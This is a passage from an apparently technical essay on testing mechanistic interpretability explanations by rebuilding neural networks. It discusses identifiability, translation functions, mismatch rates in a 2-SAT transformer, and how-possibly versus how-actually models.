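Suppose someone explains the 62-parameter adder, rebuilds it from the explanation and gets every sum right. It would be natural to conclude that the explanation is true. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The rebuild contains only what the explanation describes.
2. The rebuild matches the original network.
3. The rebuild would probably not match if the explanation were false.

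A match is strong evidence for an explanation only if a rebuild from a false explanation would rarely match. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 50% chance of being true, and a rebuild from a true explanation would match 90% of the time. If a rebuild from a false explanation would match 80% of the time, a match raises the probability to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If a rebuild from a false explanation would match 1% of the time, a match raises it to 99%.

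### What else the rebuild contains

A rebuild rarely contains only the explanation. Its author may fit numbers to the original network, as Nanda and colleagues did for their neuron polynomials, or keep parts of the original, as Paulo and Belrose did.

Extra content can also go unnoticed in the translation between the explanation and the network. An explanation is written in terms of things like clauses or waves, while a network contains lists of numbers, so comparing them requires a rule for converting one into the other. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses two systems that always give the same output, although one holds a positive number x at an internal step and the other holds 1/x. For example, one system could find the larger of two positive numbers by comparing them directly, while the other could compare their reciprocals and reverse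 the answer.

If the translation can be any function, it can turn 1/x into x, so the wrong explanation passes every test. Requiring a linear translation makes that explanation fail, because no straight line passes through more than two points on the curve 1/x. Researchers therefore need to keep the translation simple and count any numbers they fit in it as part of the rebuild.

### What counts as a match

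If a rebuild matches the original on all n randomly chosen inputs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For the 49,189 matching game states in the Breakout translation, that limit would be about 0.006% if the states were independent, but states from the same game resemble each other. The limit also applies only to inputs of the kind tested. For instance, testing a hand-written curve detector on drawn curves doesn't show how it handles photographs.

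Averages can hide differences too, as when the share of loss recovered rounded to 100% for every replacement in Nanda's transformer.

The result can also depend on how closely two internal values have to agree. Palumbo and colleagues tested the explanation of Nanda's transformer again, using linear translations fitted to the training data. For each pair a and b, the explanation predicts ten numbers after the ReLU layer: a cosine and a sine of w(a + b) for each of the five frequencies. They first treated two sets of numbers as equal if swapping them didn't change the final answer. By that rule, the explanation matched the network on every test pair. When they instead compared the numbers rounded to one decimal place, the mismatch rate was 100%.

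The rounding rule is strict because one wrong number out of ten makes the match fail. But if each number rounded correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right on about 11% of pairs. The network's values must therefore differ from the predicted ones by more than an occasional rounding error. The more forgiving rule allows these differences because they don't affect the answer, so it is largely a test of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this rule limits what they can verify about the network's internal behaviour.

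### Rival explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how many different explanations can pass the usual tests. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single setting of its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards.

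The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but use different intermediate values.

Researchers often look for the important part of a network first and interpret it afterwards. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and checked whether the remaining circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then found 45,543 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, or about 536 per circuit.

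Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with two algorithms for XOR, searching for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a candidate set of neurons, they copied its activations from a run on one input into a run on another, made the same swap in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

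The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, found 3,209 circuits that worked.

But many of the interpretations differ only in where they divide the same activations into "on" and "off". One XOR circuit has 24 interpretations. In half of them a particular neuron means "not both", and in the other half it means "neither". Both labels fit because the neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A boundary below the middle values gives "not both", and a boundary above them gives "neither". A rebuild has to reproduce the actual activations, so it could be the same network under either label.

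XOR is also easy to match by accident. It has four possible inputs, and only 16 functions map two binary inputs to one binary output. The test that swaps activations has just 16 combinations of inputs. Modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers to each, so a match is much less likely to be a coincidence. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, although the number did not fall significantly further beyond four gates.

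The 85 circuits are a more serious problem. If several parts of a network can each do the whole job, rebuilding one of them shows that it is sufficient, but not that the network depends on it. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They also argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

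Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. But researchers usually rebuild a network to support a claim about how it works, and two incompatible claims can't both be true.

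### Matching many units at once

Matching many internal units by accident is much harder than matching outputs. Suppose a false explanation gives a yes-or-no prediction for each of 20 units, each with an even chance of being right. If the predictions are independent, all 20 will be right about once in a million tries. Gromov's phase rule gives a more precise prediction, so when hundreds of trained neurons follow it, coincidence is implausible.

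The rebuilt units are often not independent. The ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of each other, so matching all ten is much weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be. If training produces one neuron with a certain property, it may produce hundreds for the same reason.

A correct description of each unit can also leave the network as a whole unexplained, as happened with the permutation networks. A close match inside the network is therefore good evidence about individual units, but the researcher still has to test what the units do together.

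### How a mechanism could work and how it does work

The philosopher Carl Craver makes a related distinction in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006). A "how-possibly" model describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and a "how-actually" model describes the mechanism that does. One of his examples is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. Their equations predicted the impulse very well, and they tentatively pictured particles in the cell membrane controlling the flow of ions. But they warned that the success of the equations was not evidence for that picture. Researchers had to study the membrane's parts to learn how it actually works.

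A rebuild that matches only the original's outputs is a how-possibly model in this sense. It shows that a network with a certain architecture can carry out the proposed algorithm, which is useful because many algorithms would not fit. But in the example of finding the larger of two numbers, network B shows only a way network A could work, and A actually works differently.

Splicing the new part into the original network does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though the rest of the network has to work with it. In *Prosthetic Models* (2010), Craver makes a similar argument about devices that take over the work of brain tissue. He argues that a working device shows that the surrounding system can use it, but is otherwise no better as evidence than a model not connected to a brain, because a device can restore a function without doing it the way the tissue did.

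If later layers work well with the output of a hand-built layer spliced into the original network, the spliced layer supplies what they need in a form they can use. But a layer trained to imitate the original could do this too, without anyone understanding how the original works.

### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues propose a more systematic way to test an explanation. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, then define one translation from activations into the explanation's terms and another back. They set out four conditions, which they call axioms, and each allows a small rate of mismatch.

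| Steps taken from the explanation | Compare the internal state after the step | Translate back, run the rest of the network and compare the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| Every step up to that point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The conditions in the bottom row are there because errors can accumulate. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on up to 10%. Nanda and colleagues mostly tested one part at a time, so they did not check for accumulated errors.

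The paper's main case is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses with two terms each, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 choices. The transformer is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

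According to the explanation, the first layer divides the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments of values to the variables make true. If any of these neurons is active enough, the network answers that the formula has a solution.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of one to three choices and is active if any of them makes the formula true. The detailed version allows exceptions. For example, one neuron is active if the formula is true when only x₀ and x₁ are true, unless it is also true when only x₁ and x₃ are. They report the upper end of the confidence interval for each mismatch rate:

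| Description of the neurons | Mismatch in which neurons are active | Mismatch in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| With exceptions | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple version describes the neurons less accurately than the version with exceptions but matches the network's final answers more closely. Its lists together contain all 32 choices, so it answers every formula correctly and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The version with exceptions never checks two of the 32 choices on their own, so it misses some formulas that have a solution. Anyone who compared only the final answers would prefer the simple version, even though it reproduces none of the network's mistakes.

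Both versions also needed an adjustment that isn't part of the explanation. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above 0.5, but when Palumbo and colleagues put the explanation into the network, they set every active neuron to 2. Without this increase, the mismatch in final answers rose to 13.5% for the simple version and 24.9% for the detailed one. They suggest that the original network may sometimes rely on several moderately active neurons together, which a description of each neuron as either on or off leaves out.

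Two further axioms, proposed as goals for future work, concern rebuilding. The weaker one requires that a compiler can turn the explanation into a network with the same architecture and number of parameters as the original. The stronger one requires the compiled network to have the original's weights as well. A good clean-room rebuild could satisfy the weaker axiom but would almost never satisfy the stronger one, since even reordering the units would break the match.

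### Simplifying a trained network or training a simpler one

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) studies networks that keep changing some of their weights while they perform a task. In one task, the network receives pairs of items that are neighbours in a hidden ranking, guesses which item ranks higher and gets feedback. It then has to compare items that have not appeared together. Training sets the fixed weights beforehand, and a small control network determines how much the other weights change after each guess.

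To find the algorithm, Levine and colleagues trained simpler and simpler networks until they reached the simplest one that could do the task. It has no hidden layer:

y = (f + P)x

Here x contains the two items' codes joined end to end, f contains the fixed weights, and P contains the changeable ones. The sign of y determines the choice. In the trained networks, the fixed weights for the first item were roughly the negatives of those for the second, so the network subtracts one item's score from the other's. Levine and colleagues idealized these weights as exactly 1 and −1. They also replaced the control network with a rule that leaves P unchanged after a correct answer and subtracts ηyx from it after a wrong one, where η sets the size of the change.

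If each item's code consists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, the squares in x sum to 2d. After a mistake, the rule changes the network's output for the same pair from y to y − 2dηy. When η = 1/d, the new output is −y, so the network switches to the correct choice.

Levine and colleagues describe two ways to justify an idealization. They either argue that it is accurate for the trained network, or they impose it as a constraint, retrain, and check whether the new network can still do the task. We learn about the trained network if the idealization is accurate, or if the network still works after a researcher puts in the ideal values and changes nothing else. Retraining lets all the other weights adjust, so success shows that some network with this constraint can do the task, which is another how-possibly result.

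The two networks for finding a maximum show how retraining could mislead. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that no unit in network A depends on x₂ alone, and trains a new network with that constraint. Training could produce network B, which is perfectly accurate and would therefore seem to confirm the mistake about A.

Levine and colleagues say they chose the idealized control rule because it was enough for basic performance on the task, and that the trained control network might produce other behaviour. Larger networks trained only on the ranking task could also join two separate rankings after seeing a pair that linked them, with 91.8% accuracy on the new comparisons. The simplest network seems unable to do this, because feedback changes only the scores of the two items shown, and joining rankings appeared to require a second set of changeable weights. Levine and colleagues did not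 analyse the version that ranked items most accurately, which has two control signals.

### Stricter checks

A rebuild can have the right outputs but the wrong internal mechanism. Making the same change inside the original network and the rebuild can rule this out, but only if the competing explanations predict different results for that change. The edits that had similar effects on permutation and addition networks did not meet this condition. Swapping activations between inputs also can't distinguish a system that holds x from one that holds 1/x.

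Testing an explanation can require replacing several parts at once. If two parts carry the same information and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing either one alone may have no effect, because the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues outline a test that replaces parts in every combination, but they can't yet run it efficiently. A network with only 20 parts has about a million combinations.

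Comparing errors can show that a rebuild solves the task differently from the original. The simple description of the 2-SAT network agrees with the network on at least 99.7% of formulas, but because the description is always right, Cohen's kappa for their errors is exactly zero, the level expected by chance. This check works only if the original makes mistakes. If the original is always right, researchers can instead compare how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest on each input.

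Another useful check is to build a network from a deliberately wrong explanation. If that network passes, the test was too easy. The wrong explanation should be plausible and have as many fitted numbers as the real one. The clock formula's 81% fit to pizza scores is one such baseline.

Adding small deliberate errors to an explanation can show how sensitive a test is. Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses produced by the first step of their 2-SAT explanation with random ones. Since each formula has ten clauses, this affected nearly 10% of formulas. The mismatch in final answers rose only from 1.28% to 3.15%, so comparing answers would miss most errors of this kind. Tests of the later steps alone did not detect these errors, because those tests used the original network's activations as input.

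Someone who writes the weights before seeing the original network's weights can't copy them or adjust the rebuild until it matches. The hand-written curve detectors meet this standard only in part. In a stricter test, someone who has never studied the network would write the weights from the explanation. A language model could also do this for a small network, although it might already know about published explanations. Some details are unpredictable, such as which frequencies a modular-addition network will use, so the researchers should decide in advance which numbers the person writing the weights may take from the original.

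Unusual inputs can show whether a match holds only under ordinary conditions. For example, the task of joining two rankings distinguishes the larger AutoHebb networks from the simplest one. But a mismatch on unusual inputs may not count against an explanation that was never meant to cover them. Two networks trained in the same way might also disagree on such inputs, so it helps to measure how much. Compact proofs cover all inputs, which removes the need to choose test inputs, but they guarantee only the original network's accuracy.

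### When a rebuild fails

A failed rebuild does not necessarily refute the explanation, because the author may have written the weights badly. Pierre Duhem argued more generally that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with all the other assumptions behind it. In the 2-SAT case, changing the activation assigned to active neurons raised the mismatch from 0.29% to 13.5%, even though the description of when each neuron is active stayed the same.

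Writing weights is hard enough that this is a real concern. Claude Opus 5's strategy for Breakout was good, but anyone who judged it by the network instead of the Python program would have rejected it.

Suppose people who rebuild a network by hand get a match 30% of the time when the explanation is true and 1% of the time when it is false. If the explanation initially has a 50% chance of being true, a match raises that to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 41%. Failure becomes stronger evidence against an explanation as people get better at writing weights.

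When a rebuild doesn't match the original network, researchers can narrow down the cause by first running the explanation as an ordinary program. If the program also disagrees with the network, at least part of the problem is in the explanation. If the program matches, either the weights were set incorrectly or the chosen architecture can't carry out the program. Comparing the program and the rebuild step by step should show where they first differ. Testing the person who set the weights on a program known to fit the architecture, such as one Tracr has already compiled, would also help.

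If the explanation is at fault, researchers may have described a part incorrectly or divided the network into the wrong parts, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Rewriting the description helps only with the first problem. Gorton's curve features, which are spread across several neurons, are an example of the second.

The pattern of failures can help distinguish these possibilities. The hand-written curve detectors had trouble with colour and texture but not with drawn curves, so the account of shape was probably sound. If they had failed on every kind of image, it would have been much harder to tell whether the explanation or the weights were wrong.
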